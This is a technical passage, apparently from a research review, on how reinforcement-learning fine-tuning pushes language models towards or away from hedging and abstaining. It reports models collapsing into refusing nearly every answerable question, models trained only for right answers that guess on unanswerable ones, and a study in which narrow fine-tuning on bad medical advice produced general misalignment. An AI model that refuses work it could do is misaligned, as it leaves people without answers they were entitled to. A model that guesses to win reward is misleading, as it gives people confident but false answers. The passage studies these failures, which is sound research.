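−Δp − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

A small increase in p costs reward at the rate Δ. It changes the KL term at a rate equal to the policy's log-odds of hedging minus the reference model's, where log-odds means the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The best policy is the one at which these two effects cancel:

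log-odds of hedging = reference log-odds − Δ/β

Taking exponentials gives the more convenient form:

odds of hedging = reference odds × exp(−Δ/β)

This is a special case of an older result. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the general version, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), the same form appears in statistical physics and control theory, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

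A model that hedges 95 per cent of the time has odds of 19 to 1. If Δ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, training multiplies these odds by exp(−2), or about 0.135. That leaves odds of 2.6 to 1, which is still a hedging rate of 72 per cent. The result depends heavily on β and on the starting point:

| β | Hedging after training, from 95% | Hedging after training, from 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 99.3% |
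| 0.05 | 26% | 94.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 4.3% |

The 72 per cent hedging rate in the first row is itself an attractor, because it is the best rate under the new objective. A policy that started this training at 50 per cent would hedge more until it reached 72 per cent. If hedging levels off there, longer training with the same settings will not reduce it.

A developer can reduce hedging further by raising Δ, lowering β or replacing the reference model. After one round at β = 0.1, the developer could make the retrained policy the new reference and run a second round. The odds of hedging would shrink by the same factor again, and hedging would fall to 26 per cent, the same as after a single round at β = 0.05.

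Lowering β has a drawback, because the KL penalty also preserves the variety of the model's replies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that if a model cannot represent the ideal mixture of valid replies, training with a very weak penalty will tend to concentrate it on ever fewer of them. Rad and colleagues derive a similar effect without any KL penalty, in which the reply that starts out most common among equally rewarded ones displaces the rest. Suppose a grader penalises "I don't know" but gives equal reward to a direct answer and to a list of three possible years. If the model initially gives the list more often, their equations imply that training will settle on the list, replacing one form of hedging with another.

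The odds formula also shows that, to keep warranted hedges, a reward must affect easy and hard questions differently. A flat bonus of 0.2 for every unhedged reply reduces the odds of hedging by the same factor on both, whereas a penalty for errors can reduce the odds on easy questions and raise them on hard ones. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstaining scores zero. Answering then gains 0.8 points on average when the model is 90 per cent likely to be right, and loses 0.6 when it is 20 per cent likely to be right. At β = 0.2, a model that initially abstains on 95 per cent of attempts at both kinds of question would end up abstaining on 26 per cent of the easy ones and 99.7 per cent of the hard ones.

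*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as β shrinks, such a policy approaches the threshold rule of answering only when the expected score is positive. The proof assumes that training can adjust the log-odds for each prompt separately.

### Why a nearly certain habit changes slowly

The odds formula predicts where training will end up but not how long it will take. Even with no KL penalty, a very strong habit can take a long time to change.

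Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, sample replies and make each one more or less probable according to how far its reward lies above or below the average. A hedged reply turns up with probability p and falls short of the average by (1 − p)Δ. An unhedged reply turns up with probability 1 − p and exceeds the average by pΔ. Each reply shifts the log-odds by its surplus or shortfall, multiplied by the probability of the other kind of reply. Adding the two contributions gives

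speed at which the log-odds of hedging fall = p(1 − p)Δ

The speed is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25Δ. At 95 per cent hedging it is 0.0475Δ, and at 99.9 per cent it is about 0.001Δ. This is saturation: the behaviour is so probable that the training signal almost vanishes. Adding up the time spent at each point gives the time needed to bring hedging down to 50 per cent:

(odds − 1/odds + 2 × ln odds) / Δ

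where the odds are those at the start. The result is about 25/Δ from 95 per cent and about 1,013/Δ from 99.9 per cent. A time unit here is an amount of training, and the number of training steps it takes depends on the learning rate. With Δ at 0.2, the two journeys take about 124 and 5,064 units.

Under the new objective, 100 per cent hedging is a repeller, like the number 4 under the doubling rule. The policy moves away from it slowly at first and then much faster. In the longer run, nearly nine-tenths of the training time is spent lowering the hedging rate from 99.9 to 99 per cent. A developer watching the rate during that period would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that training was holding the habit in place.

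Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a more general version. For any prompt, the gradient, which sets the size and direction of the update, must be small when the rewards of the model's possible replies have a small standard deviation. In the hedging example, that standard deviation is Δ√(p(1 − p)). Varied wording doesn't help unless the rewards vary too, so a model with a hundred equally rewarded ways of declining to answer is as stuck as one with a single stock phrase. Razin and colleagues mention that such small gradients are likely when training tries to reverse an existing behaviour.

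They also tested whether learning was slow because of bad luck in sampling. In one set of experiments, they taught small networks to spread their probability over several labels for each example, then rewarded one label. For some examples, the rewarded label was not among those the network had learned. The networks had so few possible outputs that the researchers could calculate the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, although it did well when the network had already learned the rewarded label. The small gradient was therefore enough to stall learning by itself.

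Saturation works in both directions. Once retraining has cut hedging on a prompt to 0.1 per cent, a later reward for hedging on that prompt will also increase it slowly at first.

### When no unhedged reply appears

When a model trains on its own samples, a reward can reinforce only the replies it produces. Many current methods sample a group of replies to each prompt, score each reply, subtract the group's average score and divide by the group's standard deviation. If every reply hedges and earns the same reward, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

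If a model hedges with probability p, the chance that a group of eight replies contains at least one unhedged reply is 1 − p⁸. That is 34 per cent when the model hedges 95 per cent of the time, and 0.8 per cent when it hedges 99.9 per cent of the time. Larger groups raise this chance, but at the 99.9 per cent rate a group of 64 would still contain an unhedged reply only about 6 per cent of the time.

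Some training methods discard groups of replies that all receive the same reward and sample again until they find a group whose rewards differ. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the average progress per sampled reply unchanged. Each training step becomes more effective but needs proportionately more samples. At 99.9 per cent hedging, a developer would need to sample about 125 groups of eight, or 1,000 replies, to get one group whose rewards differ. At 95 per cent, about three groups would be enough.

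Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the saturation problem. When groups are very large, the equations of Rad and colleagues imply that the log-odds fall at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p). The time to reach 50 per cent hedging then drops to about 8 units when starting at 95 per cent and 63 units when starting at 99.9 per cent, whatever the size of Δ. But at these starting rates, a group of eight usually contains only hedged answers, so there is no contrast to magnify.

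When a group of eight contains a single unhedged reply with a higher reward, that reply's normalised score is √7, or about 2.6, whether its reward was higher by 0.01 or by 1. A trivial preference for unhedged wording can therefore produce as big an update as a large gain in usefulness. The rare unhedged reply may also be wrong. If the model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, one unhedged reply in ten will be penalised as an error, making hedging on that question slightly more likely.

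Rad and colleagues show that if unhedged replies have probability zero, no reward, however large, can create them. Language models rarely give any reply a probability of exactly zero, but one that appears once in a million samples will almost never appear in a practical training run.

### Why supervised training starts faster

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the wait because the developer supplies the unhedged replies. Training then minimises −ln(1 − p), the prediction loss on an unhedged example, and this produces a different speed:

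speed at which the log-odds of hedging fall = p

The speed is greatest when the model hedges most, and it fades as hedging disappears. Here is how the methods compare when the aim is to reach 50 per cent, with the same learning rate and no KL penalty:

| Hedging at the start | Policy gradient, time units | Supervised training, time units | Groups of eight with an unhedged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
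| 80% | 6.5/Δ | 2.1 | 83% |
| 95% | 25/Δ | 3.9 | 34% |
| 99% | 108/Δ | 5.6 | 7.7% |
| 99.9% | 1,013/Δ | 7.9 | 0.8% |

Razin and colleagues prove a similar gap for simple linear models. If σ is the initial standard deviation of the reward, reinforcement learning time grows at least as fast as 1/σ², while supervised training time grows no faster than log(1/σ).

Supervised training can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In the hedging example, about 4 units of supervised training would reduce hedging from 99.9 to 95 per cent, and reinforcement learning would then need 25/Δ units instead of 1,013/Δ. Razin and colleagues found a comparable benefit on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. The average training reward was 0.10 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.54 when a supervised stage came first. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output did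 not match the improvement from the supervised stage.

The supervised stage could be short. With 1 per cent of the labelled examples and 40 per cent of the usual training steps, the combined method still achieved 96 per cent of the reward it reached after a full supervised stage. These experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are very small and old by current standards, and none of the rewards came from human feedback. Razin and colleagues also expected language models to be nearly certain of a particular output only in extreme cases. A model heavily trained to refuse may be such a case.

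Supervised training is fast because it imitates examples and ignores the reward. If the examples give firm answers to questions the model usually gets wrong, training will remove warranted hedges as quickly as unwarranted ones. A short supervised stage gets the model to produce unhedged replies, but to keep the warranted hedges, the examples must include hedges on hard questions or later training must reward them.

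### What the calculations leave out

The formulas treat each prompt as having its own adjustable log-odds. Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change behaviour on others. If a model hedges half the time on one kind of question and 99.9 per cent of the time on another, training on the first kind might reduce hedging on the second, even if the model never produces an unhedged answer to the second during training. Training could also remove a warranted hedge that no training example addressed.

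The escape times also assume plain gradient flow, in which training takes tiny steps in exactly the average direction. Real training takes larger steps based on noisy samples and uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the updates. Razin and colleagues point out that Adam does not help with a saturated prompt, because it rescales the combined gradient of many prompts and leaves that prompt's share as small as before.

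The factor p(1 − p) multiplies the pull of the KL penalty as well as that of the reward, so both are weak when p is near 0 or 1. The odds formula still identifies the best policy, but training may take far too long to reach it. The formula is therefore more useful for diagnosing a training run than for forecasting one. If hedging settles at an intermediate rate, the KL penalty is a likely cause. If it stays near 100 per cent while nearly all samples earn the same reward, saturation or missing samples are more likely.

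### A direct test in a fine-tuned network

In one experiment on a full-sized model, a trained behaviour stopped being stable when the objective changed. The behaviour was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one field makes a model behave badly in others. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones.

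To train a narrow version that gave bad advice only on medical questions, the researchers added a KL penalty that kept the model's replies on other subjects close to those of the original chat model. The narrow version gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

The researchers then removed the penalty and continued training on the medical examples, and the model drifted back to general misalignment. This happened with both a steering vector, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity, and LoRA adapters, which add a small number of trainable weights. When they instead added the penalty to a model that was already generally misaligned, its misalignment eventually became narrow. Training moved the model towards the solution that suited the current objective, even when it started from the other solution.

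Turner and colleagues compared the solutions to find out why training led to the general one. It fitted the medical examples better, needed a smaller change to the model's parameters, and lost performance more slowly under random disturbances. In the discussion of the work, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model must first classify each question as medical or not, and that its occasional mistakes add heavily to the training loss. A reader doubted that a capable model would often get such an easy classification wrong, and the researcher presented the idea as an untested hypothesis.

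A weaker penalty did not always confine models to the narrow behaviour. Some gave no misaligned answers at first, but showed general misalignment when the researchers scaled up the changes that training had made. The general tendency was already present, but too weak to show in the replies.

This is good evidence that removing a term from the objective can make a stable solution unstable. It is less complete evidence that general misalignment is an attractor in the strict sense, because the researchers measured how much random disturbances harmed performance but did not report whether further training repaired the damage. They also trained small additions to the model with a supervised loss, so reinforcement learning on all of the model's parameters could behave differently.

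For hedging, the nearest equivalent of the narrow solution is a policy that hedges only on questions the model is likely to get wrong. Never hedging is simpler and fits a set of easy questions just as well. If a developer used a temporary penalty to protect hedges on hard questions, then removed it and continued training on easy ones, the model might stop hedging altogether. Adding hard questions to the training data would give the selective policy a lasting advantage, but the proportion of hard questions could matter. When Turner and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with good advice on other subjects, the model still became generally misaligned even when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. When they diluted the bad advice enough to eliminate the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time, so it had barely learned the narrow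 behaviour either.

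## Can a reward for abstaining leave a model refusing every question?

A reward for abstaining can leave a model refusing nearly every question for at least thousands of training steps. Che and colleagues trained language models with the scoring rule that penalises wrong answers and gives nothing for abstaining. Under this rule, a model does best by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold. But the models almost stopped answering, even on questions they got right more than nine times in ten. This result is among the closest to showing a hedging attractor, although one of the models eventually recovered.

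### Why the reward and the KL penalty weaken together

Suppose a model answers a question with probability a and abstains otherwise, and that answering earns m points on average. The reward and the KL penalty then push the log-odds of answering at these speeds:

push from the reward = a(1 − a) × m

pull from the KL penalty = a(1 − a) × β × (reference log-odds − current log-odds)

The expected reward and the KL divergence depend on the log-odds of answering only through a, the probability of answering. Their gradients with respect to the log-odds therefore both contain a(1 − a), the factor behind ordinary saturation. When answering is rare, a barely changes with the log-odds. Lowering the log-odds from −7 to −8 reduces the chance of an answer from 0.09 to 0.03 per cent, which makes little difference to the expected reward or the KL divergence.

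The KL penalty's pull weakens as the policy drifts, because the last bracket grows too slowly to make up for the shrinking factor. For example, a model might have answered 95 per cent of the time before training and now answer 0.1 per cent of the time. With β at 0.001 and an average loss of 0.52 points per answer, the reward still pushes answering down about 50 times as hard as the KL penalty pulls it up.

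The total charge is also limited. For this model, complete abstention has a KL divergence of only about 3.0 from the reference, which costs 0.003 points at β = 0.001. A bonus for varied output, another common safeguard, contains the same vanishing factor. Swapping the two models in the KL formula removes the factor, but Che and colleagues calculate that the answering rate would then settle at a level roughly proportional to β, which is still tiny. (They call the swapped version "reverse KL", whereas *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) uses that name for the usual penalty.)

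### How hard questions can silence easy ones

The shared factor slows training but does not change its direction. If every question had its own log-odds of answering, training would raise them where answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining and lower them where it has a lower one. In a simulation of this case, coverage reached the ideal figure of 25.9 per cent.

Collapse becomes possible when the same parameters affect many questions. The invented model described earlier is right on 90 per cent of 60 easy questions and 20 per cent of 40 hard ones. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, answering gains an average of 0.6 points on an easy question and loses 2.2 on a hard one, so answering all 100 questions loses 52 points. If the model starts by answering nearly everything, lowering its log-odds of answering on all questions together raises the reward quickly. Training can do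 this before the model has learned to separate easy questions from hard ones, and the model then gives few answers from which to learn the difference.

Three conditions matter most in the proof:

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Answering every question loses points on average | The shared push favours answering. With a penalty of 1, the invented model gains 24 points by answering everything. |
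| All prompts share a bounded readout | With separate log-odds, each question follows the threshold rule. |
| Abstention is a discrete action | If the model always answers and reports its confidence, every reply gives the grader something to score. |

A readout is the calculation that turns the model's internal signals into a decision. In the mathematical model, it multiplies a confidence signal between 0 and 1 by an adjustable gain and adds a bias common to all questions. Because the signal is bounded, the log-odds of answering the most promising question can exceed those of answering the least promising one by at most the gain. With an unbounded signal, the log-odds could stay high for a few promising questions while falling for the others. The simulated model with an unbounded signal recovered the best possible score by about time 10,000. With a bounded and weakly informative signal, a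 model that always chose its more probable action was still answering nothing at time 10 million. Removing only the bound therefore shortens the collapse but does not always prevent it.

The reward can leave a model refusing every question only if the KL penalty is also weak. The invented model starts out answering 95 per cent of questions, and abstaining on all of them scores higher than this starting policy when β, the penalty's weight, is below about 0.16.

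### Why the reward rises while coverage falls

The mean reward improves throughout such a collapse, because each abstention replaces an answer that loses points on average. If the invented model can change only its shared bias, and there is no KL penalty, the equations give this course:

| Answering rate | Mean reward per question | Time units since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.494 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.260 | 48 |
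| 10% | −0.052 | 73 |
| 1% | −0.005 | 256 |
| 0.1% | −0.0005 | 1,996 |

A developer who plotted only the reward would see it rise quickly and level off near zero, much like a successful run, although the ideal policy would earn 0.36 per question by answering the easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the reward's distance below zero shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. To detect the collapse, a developer has to track how often the model answers questions it is known to get right.

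### How group normalisation changes the penalty

Many developers train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When answers are rare, this division removes the effect of the penalty's size.

A single answer among seven abstentions gets a normalised score that does not depend on the size of its reward or penalty, as with the lone unhedged reply in the previous section. A right answer scores +2.65, and a wrong answer scores −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The model therefore trains as though the penalty were 1, and training favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half.

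This can remove warranted abstentions. With a penalty of 4.5, the intended threshold is about 82 per cent, and answering a question with a 60 per cent chance of success loses 1.2 points on average. When answers to that question are rare, however, each gains about 0.53 on the normalised scale, so training makes them more common. Once they are common, the penalty makes them less frequent again. Che and colleagues calculate that the two effects balance when a group contains roughly one answer. How often the model abstains on such questions then depends on the group size, even though the developer chose the penalty to control it.

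A test of this used a four-parameter readout attached to a language model whose own parameters were left unchanged. With groups of 64 and 256 replies, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 all produced the same push once answers were rare enough. Quadrupling the group size lowered the answering rate at which this began by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

Other work on GRPO describes similar distortions. According to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), normalising the rewards in a group of two keeps only the sign of their difference. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation system in which a suggestion named by one of 40 people can receive the same credit as one named by all 40, though it calls this a worst case. Changing the reward for abstention also changes the credit for right answers in the same group. When *TIAR* (2026)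 raised the abstention reward on hard questions, a combined measure of abstention quality improved by 0.15 per cent but accuracy fell by 0.76 per cent.

Omitting the division preserves the penalty's size. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the change that Dr. GRPO, a variant of the method, makes. Che and colleagues also produced the collapse without normalisation, so omitting the division does not prevent it.

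### The collapse in a language model

For the main experiment, Che and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. They drew 80 per cent of the questions from those the model got right 15 to 35 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent from those it got right at least 90 per cent of the time. The penalty was 4.5. The model had to start each reply with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, and a refusal ended the reply. This let the researchers read the exact probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples.

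The researchers tracked 500 other questions that the model could answer. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and by step 8,000 it was no higher than 0.00002. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so almost all of its abstentions on these questions were unwarranted.

The researchers forced the model to answer and ruled out that it had forgotten the facts. They sampled 256 of these answers per question at each check. For 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the run, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence at every check that the model's chance of answering correctly exceeded the threshold.

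As a control, Che and colleagues repeated each run with the same random choices and the same KL penalty, but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 throughout. The reward signal from the hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering the easy ones, by changing parameters used for both.

The gradients also matched the theory. At the end of the collapsed runs, a test batch produced a reward gradient of zero, and the gradient of the KL penalty on the choice to answer was below 0.0000000002. In the control, the reward gradient was 108 at the same step. The mean reward rose early in two of the three runs, as predicted, but the third collapsed before the measurement period ended.

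### Why the collapse can end

According to the theory, the collapse is metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time but isn't permanent. The model still answers occasionally, and from these answers it slowly learns which questions are worth attempting. In the invented example, answering earns more reward on average than abstaining once the model answers easy questions about 2.5 times as often as hard ones, even if the rates are only 0.25 and 0.1 per cent. The shared push then reverses and answering recovers.

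The wait can be very long, because the gain that separates easy from hard questions grows only with the logarithm of time. In one simulation, the reward turned positive at about time 11,500, but a user who saw only the model's most probable action would have seen no answers until sometime between 30,000 and 50,000. Small changes in the penalty could change the waiting time by a factor of more than 100,000.

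Che and colleagues saw one language model escape, Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained only once with the penalty. The model already abstained on about half of its answerable questions, and its median probability of answering collapsed by step 10. The median stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then rose between steps 6,310 and 7,943, ending at 1.0. The mean was only 0.65, so the model still refused many answerable questions. None of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs escaped within 8,000 steps.

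A collapsed model's low answering rate makes it hard to retrain with rewards, even after the penalty is removed. At an answering probability of 0.00002, only about one in 6,000 groups of eight responses would contain an answer. By the escape-time formula, a reward advantage of Δ for answering would take about 50,000/Δ time units to bring the answering rate back to 50 per cent, compared with 25/Δ for a model that abstains 95 per cent of the time. Supervised training on example answers would take about 12 units for the collapsed model.

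### Moving abstention out of training

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, c. Abstention happens only in use, when a program withholds any answer whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. The training reward is

α × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (squared error of c)

The confidence term pushes c towards the true chance of being right, q, at a speed proportional to q − c. This push has no a(1 − a) factor because the model never stops answering. If α is zero, the model can get a higher reward by being wrong on purpose, as it can under the Brier penalty alone. If α is 1, a model that is always wrong and has zero confidence gets no push to improve, so the proposal requires α to be greater than 1, and the experiments used α = 2.

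In simulations with a penalty of 4.5, coverage came out as follows:

| Quality of the confidence signal | Best possible | Trained to choose abstention | Trained to report confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

Another simulation stopped rewarding accurate reports below the threshold of 0.75. Confidence then fell to 0.7499 and stayed there. The repair requires a learning signal at every level of confidence, as well as a reward that makes honest reports optimal.

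In three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, coverage on answerable questions rose from 47 per cent to between 78 and 81 per cent, so the model still withheld about a fifth of the answers it should have given. Accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent, and the squared error of the confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The model's confidence came from a simple linear calculation on its internal activity, which identified easy questions poorly. A single run at 7 billion parameters reached 98 per cent coverage, 94 per cent accuracy and a squared error of 0.05. Che and colleagues did not test confidence that the model states in words.

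### Does the collapse happen in ordinary training?

The language-model experiments show that the collapse can happen, but not how often. Che and colleagues chose the question mixture to meet their conditions, used only Qwen2.5 models, and represented refusal as a single symbol at a fixed position. Ordinary models write refusals as free-form text and can begin an answer before withdrawing it.

Many models may lose points by answering everything, though. Che and colleagues cite a public test of factual knowledge with a penalty of 1, on which only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero at its launch in 2025. They argue that training models like the others on this reward would at first push them towards abstaining. Their argument depends on each model abstaining when its confidence falls below a sharp cutoff, which would not describe refusals caused by safety training.

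They also explain why two earlier projects, TruthRL and TIAR, trained models to abstain without making them refuse every question. Both used a penalty of 1, which normalisation leaves unchanged, and their training data may have contained enough answerable questions for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining. They add that a rising reward over a typical training run is no evidence against collapse, since the theory predicts that reward will rise even as a model collapses.

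A penalty of 1 is no safeguard when the model gets most questions wrong. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained models that wrote their own abstentions, using this penalty and GRPO. With 64 questions per batch, the model quickly reached 100 per cent abstention and stopped learning. Larger batches avoided total collapse. On a set of questions drawn from web searches, the finished models compared with their untrained versions as follows:

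| Model | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Penalty of 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Penalty of 1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 30% |

Llama lost few right answers, so most of its new abstentions were warranted. Qwen lost almost half of its right answers. When the reward counted only right answers, the same Qwen model got 37.0 per cent right, which suggests that the reward for abstaining led it to decline many questions it could have answered.

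Gao and colleagues give a simpler explanation than the shared readout. Early in training, groups that mix abstentions with wrong answers far outnumber groups that mix abstentions with right ones, so abstaining usually scores above the group average. This explanation is compatible with the theory of Che and colleagues, but the study does not test whether the KL penalty's pull also vanished. It extends the practical finding to a second model family and to abstentions in the model's own words.

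Collapse is also less certain when the model is close to the threshold, because its accuracy can improve during training. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics, where 70.1 per cent of its answers were right at the start. At that accuracy, answering everything breaks even with a penalty of about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9.4, both runs ended with the model answering at most 3 per cent of new problems. With a penalty of about 2.9, answering lost points on average at first, but accuracy needed to rise only to about 75 per cent for answering to gain points on average, and the model kept answering in a single run.

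On a separate logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether improvement explains such recoveries. They compared a normal reward with one given at random, at the model's initial success rate, so that getting better did not increase the reward. In nine matched pairs of runs that began below the break-even point, five of the normal runs recovered and all nine of the random ones collapsed. They did not run this control for abstention. Che and colleagues started much further from the threshold, with average accuracy below 50 per cent when 82 was required. In their own simulation of a model that could improve, accuracy needed to rise by 27 percentage points but had risen by only half a point when the collapse was complete.

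Training can also push a model to the opposite extreme, where it never abstains. In one version of their experiment, Gao and colleagues first rewarded only right answers, and the model stopped abstaining. They then switched to a reward that favoured abstaining whenever none of the sampled answers was right. The model still never abstained, so this reward had no abstentions to reinforce, and 55.5 per cent of its final answers were right and 44.5 per cent wrong.

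## What happens when trained models are retrained to hedge less?

Some hedging disappears quickly once later training stops rewarding it. In the clearest cases, this happens by accident when developers train a model to get more answers right and it stops saying "I don't know". Researchers have also reduced over-refusal on purpose, although some of their experiments train a fresh model on better examples rather than correcting one that already refuses too much.

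### Training for right answers removes abstentions

When Gao and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers, it stopped abstaining altogether. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar loss of abstention in four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" when it did not know the answer, but only a right answer scored a point. Abstentions and wrong answers both scored zero, so guessing had a higher expected score than abstaining.

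The researchers then tested the models on questions that have no answer, so abstaining was always the right response. On 600 unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30 per cent of the time before training and 8 per cent afterwards. Abstention fell in all four models and on all three test sets, one of which consists of factual questions such as where all the aliens are located.

This training was not meant to penalise abstaining on unanswerable problems, since its problems came from competitions and had known solutions. Learning to attempt solvable problems was enough to change responses to problems without solutions. Che and colleagues saw the reverse, when penalties on hard questions stopped a model from answering easy ones.

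How often a model abstains at the start affects how easily training can remove the habit. By the policy-gradient formula, the training signal is more than four times as strong on a question where the model abstains 30 per cent of the time as on one where it abstains 95 per cent of the time. Song and colleagues therefore showed that a weak habit can fade in a short training run, but they did not test a strong one.

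*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests for the same loss across a wider range of questions, drawn from 20 sets. Some questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others omit a necessary detail, such as one that asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. A reply counts as an abstention if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing, so the measure includes some softened answers.

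DeepSeek R1 Distill is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning, and s1.1 is Qwen2.5 32B Instruct fine-tuned for the same purpose. When abstention was the right response, these reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the original chat models. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is supposed to help most.

Each reasoning model shares its architecture and early training with its original, so those cannot explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding right answers, because fine-tuning for reasoning also changes how a model writes. Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, which lets researchers compare the stages. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training raised abstention on most kinds of question. Reinforcement learning on mathematics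 and other tasks with checkable results then lowered it. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in the 70-billion-parameter version.

Abstention on questions with a missing detail had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training examples included few such questions. Imitating examples that always give an answer may therefore remove warranted hedges, just as rewarding right answers can.

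The models in *AbstentionBench* seldom abstained when they should have answered, so the training had few unwarranted abstentions to remove. It did improve accuracy on answerable questions. A developer who tested only those questions would see this improvement but not the worse performance on unanswerable ones.

### Did the models stop noticing that a question was unanswerable?

Several findings suggest the models could still detect some of the problems they no longer reported. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models expressed uncertainty more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. A model might write that a problem seemed incomplete, then invent the missing number and give a definite solution. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

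Instructions also restored some of the lost behaviour. Both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more when Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that described when not to answer. The share of abstentions that were warranted did not fall significantly. An instruction could not have produced well-placed abstentions if training had destroyed the ability to recognise unanswerable questions.

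However, counting doubt in the written reasoning as abstention made the measure less precise, especially for s1.1, which its developers had trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Some of that doubt may be a habit of style. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but abstention stayed about the same on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and fell on another.

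### Can a few unanswerable questions prevent the loss?

Song and colleagues tried replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions. A language model rewrote the originals, for example by changing "the numbers from 1 to 2015" to "some positive integers". On these problems only "I don't know" earned a point. The table compares this training with training on the original problems alone:

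| Model | Abstention on unanswerable word problems | Accuracy on school mathematics | Accuracy on 40 competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the models learned to abstain on most of the unanswerable problems but gave somewhat fewer right answers. A fall of seven or eight percentage points on the 40 competition problems is only about three problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30 per cent of its training data. Raising the share to half was too much for some of the larger models, with average accuracy falling from about 55 to 45 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 36 to 25 per cent in Llama.

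Song and colleagues say the mixture restores abstention, but they used it from the start of separate training runs rather than to retrain the model whose abstention rate had fallen to 8 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that the right data can prevent the loss, but not how much training would be needed to repair it.

The study also leaves some doubt about whether the new abstentions were warranted. After training on the mixture, which contained only mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99 per cent of the unanswerable factual questions. Song and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But all their tests with answerable questions were in mathematics, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored just as well. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the rewritten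 problems and judged only 87 per cent to be properly unanswerable, so training may have rewarded some unwarranted abstentions.

Training that rewards well-placed abstention has to pass a harder test, which includes answerable and unanswerable questions of the same kind.

### Retraining models that refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal is a more natural target for deliberate removal, because the refused requests are harmless by definition. Retraining may also make the model comply with harmful requests, so a useful experiment reports both how often the model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones.

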